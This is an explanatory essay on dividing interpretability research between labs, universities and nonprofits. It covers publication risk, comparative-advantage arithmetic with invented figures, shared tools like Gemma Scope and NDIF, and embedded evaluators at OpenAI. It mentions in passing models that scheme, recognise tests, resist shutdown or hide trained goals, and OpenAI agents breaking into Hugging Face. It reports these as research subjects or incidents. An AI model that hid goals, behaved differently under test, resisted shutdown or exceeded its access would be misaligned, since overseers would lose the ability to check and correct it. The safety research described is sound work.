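Independent checkers may also hope to work for the companies they check. *A Rocket–Interpretability Analogy* (2024) argues that commercial incentives pull idealistic researchers towards work that labs find useful, and that many training programmes prepare people for well-paid, prestigious jobs. A student who wants to join Anthropic next year might hesitate to challenge its best-known result. Funders can reduce these problems by paying for a replication before the outcome is known, and by agreeing to judge the team's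 work a success even if it doesn't reproduce the original result.

### The case for publishing less

In spring 2023, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit, questioned whether more openness is better. In *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous*, he argues that people who understand how AI models work will probably also be able to make them more capable. If the research succeeds well enough to matter for safety, he expects researchers to find major capability improvements before they learn enough to keep people safe. They would then have to start working in private.

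In 2023, Soares did not ask the field to work in secret, because he thought it was nowhere near such insights and that secrecy would slow its growth. He also considered it much more urgent to stop people publishing research that directly makes models more capable. He wanted researchers from different organisations to form a network, share their findings freely within it, and promise not to use them to advance capabilities.

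One commenter objected to his view on practical grounds, arguing that only people who imagine a single great insight solving interpretability would think secrecy does little harm. If progress comes from software tools that thousands of people use, complain about and repair, secrecy excludes most of the people who would improve them. The commenter would accept capabilities arriving six months sooner over five years if everyone could then look inside their models fairly easily.

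The two sides also disagreed about the evidence. In December 2022, a paper introduced H3, a language model design that can handle long texts with less computation. In an ordinary transformer, the computation for attention grows with the square of the text's length, so a text ten times as long needs 100 times as much. H3 needs only a little more than ten times as much. The H3 researchers said they drew inspiration from Anthropic's work on induction heads, which are attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current word and copy what came after it.

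*Interpretability externalities case study*, a forum post written after Hobbhahn and Chan's, presents H3 as a real example of what Soares feared. A commenter replied that other capability papers had also credited interpretability, but that as far as he knew none had contributed to the best models. He didn't think this settled the matter, because few ideas of any kind survive when developers scale up, so each failure is weak evidence, and a single success could have a very large effect.

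Hobbhahn and Chan similarly warned in April 2023 that five harmless minor publications are poor evidence that a major one will be safe. They also suspected that interpretability had not helped capabilities much because it wasn't yet good enough to help anyone, including safety researchers. If so, it will help capabilities more as it improves.

Newer evidence has complicated the reply to Soares. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (August 2025), Potts, one of the researchers behind AxBench, defended the field against people who think it is useless. He credits interpretability with several improvements to AI models, including H3, a related design, and a change that improved image models. He also argues that studying how transformers track word order led to better methods, which helped make today's very long prompts possible.

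This last example would be a major capability gain from interpretability if it counts as interpretability at all. Potts calls it interpretability "in a broad sense", and most of it didn't involve finding features or circuits. If his definition is accepted, what Soares worried about has already happened. Nobody has yet shown that interpretability in the narrow sense produced a major advance in frontier models. Potts also admitted that he couldn't point to a success story for safety, though Anthropic's audit of Sonnet 4.5, published later that year, is at least a candidate.

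Two developments in 2026 make Soares's argument more relevant than it was in 2023. OpenAI's talks with Goodfire suggest that a leading developer sees value in interpretability, though that value might lie in safety. If Cammarata is right that most neurons are readable, the field may also be much closer to the kind of understanding Soares had in mind.

### Which institutions each side favours

People who want to publish almost everything should prefer universities, where researchers have to publish anyway, and nonprofits with no product to protect. They should also want labs to release more models like Gemma.

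Soares's conclusion favours nonprofits that can keep secrets over universities and labs. A university student can't build a career on work that nobody is allowed to read. Labs are good at secrecy, but the people they share private findings with include the colleagues building their next model. Stephen Casper, one of several researchers whose views Hobbhahn and Chan collected, thought risky work should go to people who don't stand to profit from it. That would exclude lab employees who own shares in their company.

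One participant in the H3 discussion thought that exploratory research on how transformers work mostly helps capabilities, because improving a model is easier than making it safe and more people are working on improvement. They thought research aimed at a specific safety question, such as what a model values, gives those people less to use. If this is right, pragmatic results are safer to publish than ambitious ones, and a funder who moves ambitious work from labs to universities would be moving the most sensitive research to the institutions least able to keep it private. A supporter of ambitious work replied that it might reveal problems that nobody would have known to target.

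Hobbhahn and Chan proposed that researchers first show work with high potential to advance AI capabilities to a few trusted people, and publish the rest widely. Nanda thought this mattered less than choosing good projects, and that newcomers worried about it far too much. On the evidence so far, publishing should remain the default. ARC's study of a 432-weight network is very unlikely to help anyone build a better chatbot. But a tool that showed developers which parts of a large model were wasting computation would deserve a private review first, and a nonprofit could organise that review more easily than a university department.

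### Signs that nobody is checking

The most obvious sign of a badly checked field is important claims that rest on one team's private model. If such a claim is wrong, nobody outside the team can find the mistake. Cammarata's estimates may have other weaknesses, but they are easier to trust in this respect because GPT-2 XL and Qwen3-32B are public, so a university could label the same neurons again.

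Researchers can also have plenty of public models and still do very little checking. One sign of this is that they compare each new method only with older versions of the same method, as they did for a while with sparse autoencoders (SAEs).

Results that depend on a single training run are another bad sign. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) cites a finding by Paulo and Belrose that two SAEs trained on the same data learn substantially different features if they start from different random numbers. If a paper reports a "deception feature" in a model, a reviewer should ask whether it also appears in a second SAE.

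Checks can also share a weakness. Most of the work on AxBench used Gemma 2 models and the same kind of AI judge. Jørgensen and Hansen noticed that the judge sometimes gave a concept rating of zero to answers that clearly included the concept. A bias in the judge could affect every paper that relies on it, so five papers that agree might provide much less evidence than five independent checks.

A foundation can look for these problems by asking each applicant to name a result in their area that an outside team tried and failed to reproduce. If none of them can, probably very few people have tried to reproduce results in that area.

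## Assigning tasks by comparative advantage

A lab usually has better models, more computing power and more engineers than a university, so its researchers may be more productive at every interpretability task. Even then, the lab shouldn't necessarily do every task, because a researcher who spends a year explaining a small network can't spend that year auditing the next Claude.

To divide the work by comparative advantage, a funder estimates how much pragmatic work each institution would have to drop to do one unit of ambitious work, then gives the ambitious work to the institution that would drop the least. Economists call the dropped work the opportunity cost, and the institution with the lowest opportunity cost has the comparative advantage in ambitious work.

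### An example with ten researchers each

Suppose a lab and a university each employ ten interpretability researchers. In a year, a lab researcher can produce 3 units of ambitious work or 12 units of pragmatic work. A university researcher can produce 2 units of either. (These numbers are invented.)

The lab has an absolute advantage in both kinds of work. But a lab researcher gives up 12 pragmatic units to produce 3 ambitious ones, or 4 for each, while a university researcher gives up only 1 for each. So the university has a comparative advantage in ambitious work, and the lab in pragmatic work.

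The table compares three ways to produce the same 25 units of ambitious work.

| Arrangement | Lab staff on ambitious work | University staff on ambitious work | Ambitious units | Pragmatic units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both split their staff evenly | 5 | 5 | 25 | 70 |
| University specialises in ambitious work | 1⅔ | 10 | 25 | 100 |
| Lab does all the ambitious work | 8⅓ | 0 | 25 | 40 |

The extra 30 units come from five swaps, one for each researcher the university can move. In each swap, a university researcher moves from pragmatic to ambitious work, which adds 2 ambitious units and removes 2 pragmatic ones. The lab then moves two-thirds of a researcher the other way, which removes 2 ambitious units and adds 8 pragmatic ones. Each swap therefore adds 6 pragmatic units and leaves the amount of ambitious work unchanged.

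The last row shows the result of confusing absolute with comparative advantage. The field produces 60 fewer pragmatic units than it could have, and does worse than if nobody had specialised. A director could make this mistake by correctly noting that lab researchers produce 3 ambitious units and university researchers only 2, then concluding that the lab should do the ambitious work.

The example can also include a nonprofit with ten researchers who can each produce 2.5 ambitious or 5 pragmatic units. The nonprofit gives up 2 pragmatic units for each ambitious one, which puts it between the university and the lab. The university should therefore do the first 20 units of ambitious work the field wants, the nonprofit the next 25, and the lab any beyond 45.

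If all three split their staff evenly, they produce 37.5 ambitious and 95 pragmatic units. The best arrangement produces the same 37.5 ambitious units and 135 pragmatic ones. The university does only ambitious work, the lab does only pragmatic work, and the nonprofit puts seven people on ambitious work and three on pragmatic work. An institution in the middle of the ranking will often have a mixed programme like this, which doesn't mean it lacks focus.

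### When the lab should do the ambitious work

The university loses its advantage in ambitious work if a lack of computing power slows that work enough. If a university researcher can still produce 2 units of pragmatic work but only *a* units of ambitious work, the university gives up 2/*a* pragmatic units for each ambitious unit, which equals the lab's 4 when *a* is 0.5. If *a* is below 0.5, the lab should do the ambitious work.

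At 0.4, for example, the university gives up 5 pragmatic units for each ambitious one. An even split now yields 17 ambitious and 70 pragmatic units. Moving the whole university to pragmatic work, while the lab makes up the missing ambitious work, raises the pragmatic total to 72. Keeping the old specialisation lowers it to 68. A funder who puts the university on the wrong side of 0.5 therefore loses only 4 pragmatic units when the true figure is 0.4, but 16 when it is 0.1.

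A shortage of computing power changes who should do which work only if it reduces one kind of output more than the other. If it halves everything the university does, so that a researcher produces 1 unit of either kind, the university still gives up 1 pragmatic unit for each ambitious one and should keep doing the ambitious work. People who argue that universities are too poor for ambitious research often don't show that the lack of money reduces ambitious work more than pragmatic work.

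The threshold also has to be applied to each task separately. A university researcher produces almost nothing when tracing circuits in Claude, because Anthropic keeps the weights private, but may lose very little by working without a cluster on theory or a network with 432 weights. Averaging these tasks into one rate for "ambitious work" could put the university on the wrong side of the threshold for both.

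### Labs pragmatic, universities ambitious

The simplest real-world version of the example would keep labs on pragmatic work and leave ambitious work to universities. Amodei's argument in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025) fits this plan. He wrote that interpretability suits academic and independent researchers because it has "the flavor of basic science" and many parts of it don't need huge computing resources. He wanted many more of them to join, and thought neuroscientists especially should consider it, since data is much easier to collect from an artificial network than from a brain.

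In his essay, Amodei asked everyone to do more interpretability research, but he didn't propose a division of labour. He encouraged Google DeepMind and OpenAI to invest more and gave them a commercial reason, which was that Anthropic would try to use interpretability to win business in industries that value explanations for decisions. Anthropic was "doubling down", and wanted interpretability to reliably detect most problems in models by 2027. That goal is practical, but the progress that made Amodei optimistic came largely from ambitious work on features and circuits. Anthropic's interpretability team has since shifted towards applied research, so the essay is no longer a good guide to what the company will do.

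Academics haven't asked for this division either. Potts wants the field to commit further to deep theory, but also to produce richer analyses of things people care about and more concrete improvements to models. He says that if his livelihood depended on assessing a model's risks, he would rely on adversarial tests of behaviour in the near term and invest seriously in interpretability for the long term. He expects the tests to start failing as the stakes rise.

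David Bau runs the university group that publishes puzzles about tiny transformers. *In Defense of Curiosity* (Bau, 2025) divides the group's research into three kinds. The first, which Bau calls the most pragmatic, aims to catch models whose output differs from what they represent internally. The second uses interpretability to teach people things that AI systems have learned. Bau considers this the most important kind and thinks researchers do too little of it. The third addresses scientific questions, such as how a model represents meaning independently of language. A funder who labelled the group "ambitious" would therefore overlook much of its work.

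His favourite example of teaching people also came from outside his group. Lisa Schut and her colleagues extracted chess concepts from AlphaZero, a chess-playing system that DeepMind built, and taught them to grandmasters. Nanda said in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that makes a podcast about AI risks, that the team used problems AlphaZero could solve and the grandmasters couldn't. Schut led the work with Been Kim, who runs another of DeepMind's interpretability teams, so this university professor's example of the research he values most was partly a lab project.

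Universities may also be less welcoming than the plan assumes. Amodei had heard reports that a major conference rejected a popular interpretability workshop on what looked like a pretext, and Potts describes reactions to the field that range from scepticism to dismissal. If reviewers dislike interpretability, university researchers will have to spend more time defending it than lab researchers do.

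Despite these problems, the plan has become more useful since DeepMind's and Anthropic's teams changed direction. A foundation can't reassign their staff, so it has to work around their choices. Suppose the lab in the example already does only pragmatic work and the university splits its staff evenly. Moving the rest of the university's staff to ambitious work produces 10 more ambitious units and 10 fewer pragmatic ones. If the foundation paid the lab to produce those 10 ambitious units instead, the lab would produce 40 fewer pragmatic ones. The foundation can no longer use a swap to get more of one kind of work without losing any of the other, but funding ambitious work at the university still sacrifices the least pragmatic work.

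### Can only labs do ambitious work at scale?

The opposite view is that ambitious work belongs in labs because nobody else can do it on models that matter. The field's history gives this some support. According to Amodei, Chris Olah was one of the first to try to understand every part of a network systematically, and he pursued this at Google, then OpenAI, then Anthropic.

Anthropic found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized commercial model, but Amodei thinks even a small model may contain a billion concepts or more. If so, Anthropic had found about 3% of them at most. A university with a handful of GPUs has little chance of finding the rest.

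This argument is stronger than the claim that labs are better at ambitious work, since it implies that the university would produce almost nothing. Where that is true, comparative advantage also implies that labs should do the work. It seems true of circuit tracing in closed models and of very large feature dictionaries, but it isn't true of ARC's theory or of research on tiny models.

In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, Gao argues that a method too expensive for frontier models can still be a critical step towards understanding them, because it lets researchers start with few assumptions about what they will find. This is his answer to the objection, which supporters of scale could raise, that results on tiny models are worthless unless someone extends them. A commenter on his post would start with even simpler models, fully explaining those with one layer before moving on to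 two layers and then four, and has proposed a new research organisation to do it. If they are right about the order of the work, labs have little advantage in the early steps and a large one later.

Another possible explanation is that labs moved away from ambitious work because pragmatic work became more valuable, in which case they may be as good at ambitious work as they ever were. When Olah's programme began, labs had much less pragmatic work to give up, because models didn't yet scheme, recognise tests or resist shutdown in ways worth studying. If a lab researcher could then have produced only 3 pragmatic units a year instead of 12, the lab would have given up 1 pragmatic unit for each ambitious one, the same as the university.

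AI tools could reverse this. Another of Gao's commenters thinks researchers should call an ambitious agenda promising if it could lead somewhere after ten years of effort, perhaps with a lot of AI labour. An institution with more computing power can run more AI labour. If this multiplied a lab researcher's ambitious output by five and changed nothing else, the lab would give up only 0.8 pragmatic units for each ambitious one, and should do the ambitious work. But if the tools sped up audits just as much, the lab would still give up 4. A funder should therefore compare how much the tools speed up each kind of work, because even large gains in labelling neurons would not move the ambitious work to labs if audits gained as much.

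Labs also don't all need to make the same choice. One reader welcomed the difference between Gao's approach at OpenAI and Nanda's at DeepMind, as long as both teams keep publishing. Comparative advantage applies between two labs just as it does between a lab and a university. A company whose team is already good at training sparse models gives up less by continuing that work than a rival would by starting it.

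### More pragmatism everywhere

DeepMind's team wants the next researcher, whether in industry or academia, to choose pragmatic work. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* argues that the field does too much curiosity-driven basic science relative to its value, because many researchers enjoy it most. The team accepts that some of the field should keep doing it, though its members disagree about how much. They find it "pretty hard to tell" whether ambitious reverse engineering in particular is overcrowded.

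Nanda's own change of mind is mostly about the value of ambitious work. He told 80,000 Hours that he had gone from expecting a low chance of "an incredibly big deal" to a high chance of a "medium big deal". He still thought it had been right to find out how far the ambitious approach could go.

Lowering the value placed on ambitious work affects some institutions before others. An institution should do ambitious work only if a unit of it is worth more than the pragmatic work the institution would give up. If a funder in the three-institution example thinks an ambitious unit is worth 5 pragmatic ones, all three institutions should do ambitious work. If the funder lowers this value to 3, the lab should switch to pragmatic work, and at 1.5 the nonprofit should switch too. The university should switch only when the value falls below 1. So someone can agree with DeepMind that the field needs more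 pragmatism and still think every university researcher should keep doing ambitious work.

DeepMind could object that the example underrates what universities can do, since its team thinks simple methods may particularly suit outsiders. AxBench, which tested a popular method with modest resources and changed how people saw it, suggests this is true of at least some pragmatic tasks. If a university researcher could produce 6 pragmatic units, the university would give up 3 for each ambitious one. It would then come after the nonprofit in the ranking, and a funder who valued an ambitious unit at 2.5 pragmatic ones should want the university to do pragmatic work.

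The disagreement between this position and the plan to assign ambitious work to universities depends partly on how much useful pragmatic work an academic can do without access to a frontier model, which nobody has established.

The DeepMind team also uses "comparative advantage" to ask what interpretability researchers should do compared with other safety researchers. Its list of their strengths includes working with model internals, explaining one behaviour in depth, testing several hypotheses about a messy phenomenon, picking out the main factors behind a particular response, and discovering things nobody thought to look for. Many academics share these strengths, which may be why the team thinks its advice applies to them. But a list of strengths doesn't show what each institution gives up by taking on a task. Two institutions with the same strengths could still need different assignments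 if only one can examine an unreleased model.

The team says it has a lot of autonomy and denies recommending pragmatic work for the company's benefit. It points out that several people outside the AI companies had argued for a similar approach. Some of them influenced the team, so their agreement isn't fully independent evidence, but it does weaken any suspicion that the company's interests shaped the recommendation.

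### Should anyone assign the work?

Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, objected to this way of thinking in a comment under DeepMind's post. He argued that when researchers focus on impact, comparative advantage and results within ten years, they steer themselves away from important scientific contributions, which often come from open-ended curiosity. Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how their theories would change the world, especially before they had developed them.

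Rohin Shah, a DeepMind researcher whom the team credits with seeing many of its points first, replied that the vast majority of the world's progress comes from what Ngo had called "marginalist" approaches. He argued that anyone who thinks these approaches can succeed should therefore generally favour them, and he wanted Ngo to acknowledge that many people think they can.

Ngo then withdrew the word "marginalist" because he had used it for two different complaints: that some people no longer try to make models safer and mainly produce evidence to persuade politicians, and that others do try, but as engineers. He wanted more work that resembled science, meaning work that might reveal something fundamental about intelligence and whose success people could recognise in advance. He included ambitious interpretability in this. Pragmatic interpretability looked to him like engineering that might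 gradually turn into persuasion. For example, research on stopping models from acting differently during tests could help fix the models, or it could end up mostly as evidence for lab leaders.

Shah kept his position but pointed out that "engineering" here includes much of what most people call science, including much academic work. He and Ngo also found a deeper disagreement. Ngo thinks work has to aim at something principled to be robustly good, and that much of the rest of AI safety might do harm or cancel itself out. Shah thinks every part of the field, including the scientific part, has at least a 10% chance of making things worse, but he still expects engineering work as a whole to reduce risk substantially. A funder who shares Ngo's doubts will want more ambitious work whatever the output rates are, because a unit of pragmatic work may be worth nothing.

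Ngo's point about prediction is a serious problem for the rule, because nobody can calculate what an institution gives up if nobody can guess what its researchers will discover. But the objection is much stronger against assigning research questions than against assigning positions and equipment, since a funder can choose where people work without choosing what they discover. Even Newton, who didn't need a theory of change, needed time and a salary, and a funder can ask whether a university or a lab is more likely to provide both to a curious person.

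Letting curiosity decide who works on what also creates a bias. If researchers prefer beautiful problems, as the DeepMind team believes, too many people will work on them. Another commenter argued more harshly that curiosity drove much of the AI progress that safety researchers now worry about. Ngo answered that early AI researchers were trying to understand cognition, and that the field set this aside when it began to optimise measurable results. His answer doesn't help a funder tell in advance which kind of curiosity is safe and which is dangerous.

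Bau defends curiosity with a story about Galileo. In 1600, glassmakers at Murano, near Venice, were making lenses for spectacles, which Bau treats as the pragmatic work of its day. In 1608, a Dutch spectacle-maker tried to patent a spyglass. Galileo heard of it the next year, built his own, and raised the magnification from three times to twenty. The Venetian Senate doubled his salary because the instrument could show ships hours before they were visible to the naked eye. He then pointed it at the sky, though there was no practical reason to do so.

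A reader objected that Galileo wasn't idly curious, since he had long struggled with the great scientific questions of his time. Bau agreed and revised the story. The revised version is a good argument for letting some people follow questions with no visible use, but it does little to show that the work shouldn't be divided. Galileo used lenses that craftsmen had learned to make for other customers, and he was paid by a government that wanted to spot ships.

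Companies also do research out of curiosity. The experiment on test awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5, which the DeepMind team uses as its main example of pragmatic work, began when Lindsey's team wondered what would happen if they steered the model towards believing it was in real use. In another project that Lindsey supervised, researchers asked what the "Assistant" character in a chatbot is, and spent a month or two trying things with no clear goal. They asked whether they could make the model harder to manipulate only after they had found a direction in the activations that seemed to represent the character, and which they could strengthen. Lindsey finds measurable tasks useful for checking a result at the end, but not very helpful along the way.

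So a funder can accept much of what Ngo says about how discoveries happen and still send researchers to different institutions. Someone curious about Claude's behaviour should probably be at Anthropic, while someone curious about what an explanation is can work almost anywhere.

### Averages and individuals

A funder can apply comparative advantage correctly and still assign tasks badly if it uses average output rates, because the right assignment depends on how much the next researcher would add.

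Suppose, with invented numbers, that ten lab researchers together produce 96 pragmatic units, an average of 9.6 each. The first few run urgent audits, but the audits are fully staffed by the time the lab hires the tenth, who adds only 2 units. This person would produce 3 units of ambitious work, so by moving them the lab would give up about 0.7 pragmatic units for each ambitious one, less than the university's 1. Using the average output instead would give 3.2, which overstates what the lab would lose. The lab should keep most of its staff on pragmatic work but let the tenth researcher try to explain a network.

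This could soon matter at Anthropic, which has been moving many more people onto safety projects. If it has more people than the most urgent problems need, the company may be able to take on more ambitious research than its priorities suggest. An additional person can also contribute more than the average team member. For example, a large training run may be too much for one engineer to keep going but possible with two.

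Differences between people in the same institution also matter. Suppose the university's ten researchers are five theorists, who can each produce 3 ambitious units or 1 pragmatic unit, and five engineers, who can each produce 1 ambitious unit or 3 pragmatic units. The university still averages 2 units per researcher on either kind of work. But an engineer gives up 3 pragmatic units for each ambitious one, while a nonprofit researcher gives up only 2. The best plan now assigns the theorists and nine of the nonprofit's ten researchers to ambitious work, and the engineers to pragmatic work. With the lab still fully pragmatic, the three institutions produce the same 37.5 ambitious units as before, but 140 pragmatic units instead of 135.

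The gain of 5 is small because the university's average already showed fairly well where most of the work should go. The gain would be larger if people within each institution differed widely, as they may in interpretability. Lindsey's team had five members when the DeepMind team described it, so one person with unusual judgement could change its rates a lot. Motivation matters too. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* acknowledges that people often get much more done on work they find satisfying, so a reluctant theorist moved to audits might complete fewer than their skills would suggest.

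A grant programme can allow for this by funding people and teams for particular tasks, without first deciding whether universities or labs should do them. The funder would then use institutional averages only as a starting point for judging applicants it knows nothing else about.

### Estimating the output rates

Nobody appears to have measured how much ambitious or pragmatic interpretability work a researcher produces at a lab, a university or a nonprofit, so a claim that one of them has a comparative advantage is an informed guess.

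Estimating the rates is a little easier than it looks, because ambitious and pragmatic work don't need a common unit. The ranking only requires each unit to mean the same thing at every institution. If someone redefines an ambitious unit to be twice as large, every institution gives up twice as much pragmatic work to produce one, and the order stays the same. The funder needs a common unit only when deciding how much ambitious work to buy.

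The most direct method would be to give teams from different institutions the same two tasks. For pragmatic work, the search for a hidden goal trained into a model is already a suitable test. When Anthropic ran it as a competition, as Nanda told 80,000 Hours, most teams succeeded, and one with a sparse autoencoder won. For ambitious work, teams could try to explain ARC's small networks. Suppose lab teams find 8 hidden goals in three months or explain 2 networks in the same time, while university teams find 4 goals or explain 2 networks. The lab then gives up 4 goals for each network and the university gives up 2, so the university has the advantage in explaining networks. (These results are invented.)

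Such a contest would probably understate a lab's pragmatic output, because it gives every team the same models, and access to better models is one of a lab's main advantages. The tasks can also be easier than the real problem. The DeepMind team notes that researchers in the hidden-goal experiment had a dataset with some obviously suspicious training documents, so some of the solutions amounted to a sophisticated search. And a team's results on tiny networks may not predict its results on larger ones.

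Researchers who change jobs offer another source of evidence. A study could compare the same person's work before and after a move from a university to a lab, with experts rating it without knowing where it was done. This controls for talent better than comparing two different groups. But people often move because they want to change projects, and experts will recognise famous papers even with names and affiliations removed.

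The changes of direction at DeepMind and Anthropic come closer to showing the trade-off itself. Someone could count the ambitious and pragmatic results each team produced in the two years before its change and the two years after. If a team produced three fewer ambitious results and nine more pragmatic ones, then each ambitious result had been taking the place of about three pragmatic ones. But the models also became more capable over the same period, which gave researchers more behaviour to study. Some of the extra pragmatic results would therefore have appeared anyway, and the estimate would be too high.

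The easiest option is to ask team leaders what they would do with one more researcher and what they would drop if they lost one. Their answers would be biased, because applicants for funding don't want to call any of their own projects useless. But the questions are about the effect of adding or losing one researcher, not the team's average output, and a funder can ask them in every application.

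A funder may not need precise estimates. In the two-institution example, the university's ambitious output could fall to a little over a quarter of the assumed rate before the assignment changed. When a rough estimate is that far from changing the assignment, better measurement is unlikely to affect the decision. If the institutions look nearly equal, the funder can choose either one with little loss of output, and can base the choice on openness or independence.

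## Moving models, tools and people between institutions

Dividing the work helps only if each institution can use what the others produce. The earlier example, with ten researchers at a lab and ten at a university, took this for granted. Specialising added 30 units of pragmatic work and kept ambitious work at 25 units, but it also raised the university's part of that ambitious work from 10 units to 20. Suppose an ambitious unit is worth 4 pragmatic ones when a lab can use it and nothing otherwise. If three-quarters of the university's results never reach a lab in a usable form, specialising wastes another 7.5 ambitious units. Those are worth 30 pragmatic units, so the whole gain disappears. (These numbers are invented, like the rest of the example.)

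An exchange can also change who should do a task. A university researcher without enough GPUs might produce only 0.1 units a year when tracing circuits in a large open-weight model, and so give up 20 pragmatic units for each ambitious one, while the lab gives up 4. If somebody lends the researcher hardware that raises output to 1 unit, the university gives up only 2 and should take over the task. Conversely, if free tools raised the university's pragmatic output from 2 units to 10 without improving its ambitious work, it would give up 5, and the lab should do the ambitious work. A funder who pays for an exchange should therefore compare the institutions again afterwards.

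Four arrangements are common enough to compare.

| Arrangement | What moves | Who usually pays | Shortage it relieves | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Released tools | Code, trained dictionaries and open weights | The developer that releases them | Computing power and engineering | Closed models, and whatever the developer keeps |
| Shared infrastructure | Experiments go in and activations come back | Government | GPUs and memory | Closed models and most training data |
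| Outsiders inside a lab | People go in and reports come out | Varies; the lab may cover only computing | Access to unreleased models | Questions outside the agreed scope, and findings the lab can keep private |
| Fellowships and research contracts | People, skills and private data | Labs, other companies or donors | Experience, and knowledge of which problems matter | Independence from the host |

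### Tools that developers give away

Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope 2 in December 2025. It covers every size of Gemma 3, a family of open-weight models with 270 million to 27 billion parameters, and includes sparse autoencoders (SAEs) for every layer. It also includes transcoders, which resemble SAEs but learn to predict a layer's output from its input. Researchers can use the transcoders to follow features from one layer to the next.

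DeepMind said it stored about 110 petabytes of data and trained more than 1 trillion parameters to make the collection. By the earlier estimate, the activations needed to train one SAE for each layer of an 8-billion-parameter model fill 262 terabytes, so DeepMind stored about 420 times as much. No university group with four GPUs could have done this, but a student can download a finished SAE and start using it the same day.

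The best evidence of outside use comes from the first Gemma Scope, which DeepMind released in 2024 for Gemma 2. AxBench and the papers responding to it all depended on Gemma Scope. DeepMind also credits the release with helping research on hallucination and on information stored in a model but withheld from its answers. DeepMind benefited too, because outside researchers ran several independent tests of its SAEs.

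DeepMind may not make a third collection for its next models, though. Its interpretability team announced its turn towards pragmatic work in the same month as the second release, and nothing obliges the company to continue the series. Outsiders can keep using the files they have downloaded, but the model those files describe will be increasingly out of date.

Anthropic developed its circuit-tracing method on Claude, and in May 2025 it released a code library that applies the method to open-weight models. Two participants in the Anthropic Fellows Program led the work, and Decode Research, which runs the website Neuronpedia, built the interface.

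Given a prompt, the library uses transcoders to break the model's computation into active features, then calculates how much each feature contributes to later features and to the answer. It discards the weakest links and draws the rest as a graph. The user can then change a feature and see whether the answer changes as the graph predicts. The library used transcoders from Gemma Scope for Gemma 2 2B, one of the first models it supported, so Anthropic's tool depended partly on DeepMind's release.

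Several groups soon built on the method. EleutherAI wrote its own version and trained transcoders for it. Goodfire tried it on a GPT-2 task whose mechanism other researchers had already worked out, so it could check the graph against their findings. By August 2025 researchers from both organisations had joined others from Anthropic, DeepMind and Decode to publish a shared account of what the method could and couldn't do. The method spread unusually quickly, probably in large part because working code had been released. Outsiders with only the paper would have had to train the transcoders and write the software first.

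Neither release includes the record of how the model learned. Ai2, a nonprofit AI institute in Seattle, publishes that record for its Olmo 3 models. Goodfire used it to investigate preference training, in which developers show a model pairs of responses and train it towards the preferred one. Goodfire's researchers needed the response pairs, versions of the model saved during training, the training recipes, and tests that showed how behaviour changed, as well as the finished model. Olmo 3 is less capable than the best closed models, but it may be the better model to study for someone who wants to trace a behaviour to its cause in the training data.

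### Lending researchers a large model

Released tools don't help a researcher whose computer can't load the model. The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) runs large open-weight models on shared hardware and lets researchers examine the models' internals over the internet. David Bau leads the project at Northeastern University. The US National Science Foundation awarded it $9 million in 2024, and a supercomputing centre at the University of Illinois provides hardware.

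A request takes five steps:

1. The researcher writes an experiment in Python with a free library called NNsight, which loads an outline of the model without its weights.
2. In the code, the researcher names the layers to read or change, and marks the values to bring back.
3. NNsight packages these instructions and sends them to NDIF with the prompt.
4. NDIF passes them to a copy of the model that is already loaded on its GPUs. The model processes the prompt, and the researcher's code reads or changes the activations at the chosen layers.
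5. NDIF returns the marked values, and the researcher analyses them on an ordinary computer.

Sharing one hosted copy of a large model saves a lot of hardware. An early model on NDIF was Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, whose weights take up 810 GB at two bytes each. Holding them takes 11 A100 GPUs with 80 GB of memory each, and the typical academic has about four. Most researchers need a loaded model for only a few hours a week, so one copy can serve many of them.

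Step 2 can greatly affect the size of the download. Suppose a student wants to train a probe on one layer of this model, using 10,000 texts of 500 tokens each. Downloading the activations for every token would mean transferring about 164 GB. If the student needs only the last token of each text, the download is about 330 MB.

NDIF decides which models to host, and its choices change with hardware and demand. It publishes a live list of running models, which funders should check before assuming that a project can use a particular one. The smaller Llama 3.1 models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, were among the early choices. Newer models are harder to host, because one as large as Kimi K3 could crowd out several smaller models that more people want.

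The service lets universities use open-weight models that they can't afford to run themselves. It can't provide anything the developer hasn't released, so it doesn't help anyone who needs Claude or GPT.

### What became of the promise to let evaluators in

In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let independent evaluators work inside their companies. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised them "employee-like access". The promises came after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, in July.

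Researchers quickly proposed what such access should involve. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, from the AI policy research organisation GovAI, recommended continuous assessment, detailed public reports at least every three months, and a clear way to escalate concerns. Under its proposal, assessors would examine at least how a company monitors its internal AI agents, the security controls on those agents, and the alignment of its models. A day later OpenAI published its own priorities, as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*. One principle was that companies should have time to fix problems before assessors publish them.

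On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. METR and Transluce are nonprofits that test AI systems. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI linked the embedded assessments to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement in which it had accepted independent assessments of its safety controls.

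Goodfire's part is the most relevant to interpretability. Its researchers will work at OpenAI and use Goodfire's platform to examine what happens inside models during training. In the text that Mowshowitz quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI says the aims are monitoring training runs, debugging and alignment. The findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, who will use them to make models safer, but Goodfire will publish some of what it learns as the work goes on.

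Goodfire's announcement promises "deep access to OpenAI's internal models and systems", a phrase that Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) criticises as vague. The Chinese technology site IT之家 gives slightly more detail in its summary of the announcement, *OpenAI 与 Goodfire 达成 AI 安全合作，此前曾探讨超 50 亿美元收购*. It says the access includes internal signals from training, and that Goodfire will look for known risks and for anomalies that ordinary monitoring may miss.

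This access is valuable because Goodfire may be able to catch a problem while OpenAI can still change the training, which is impossible with a finished open-weight model. But Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work for OpenAI, and that seems right. A company that examines a client's product for the client's engineers can be very useful to them without telling the public whether the product is safe.

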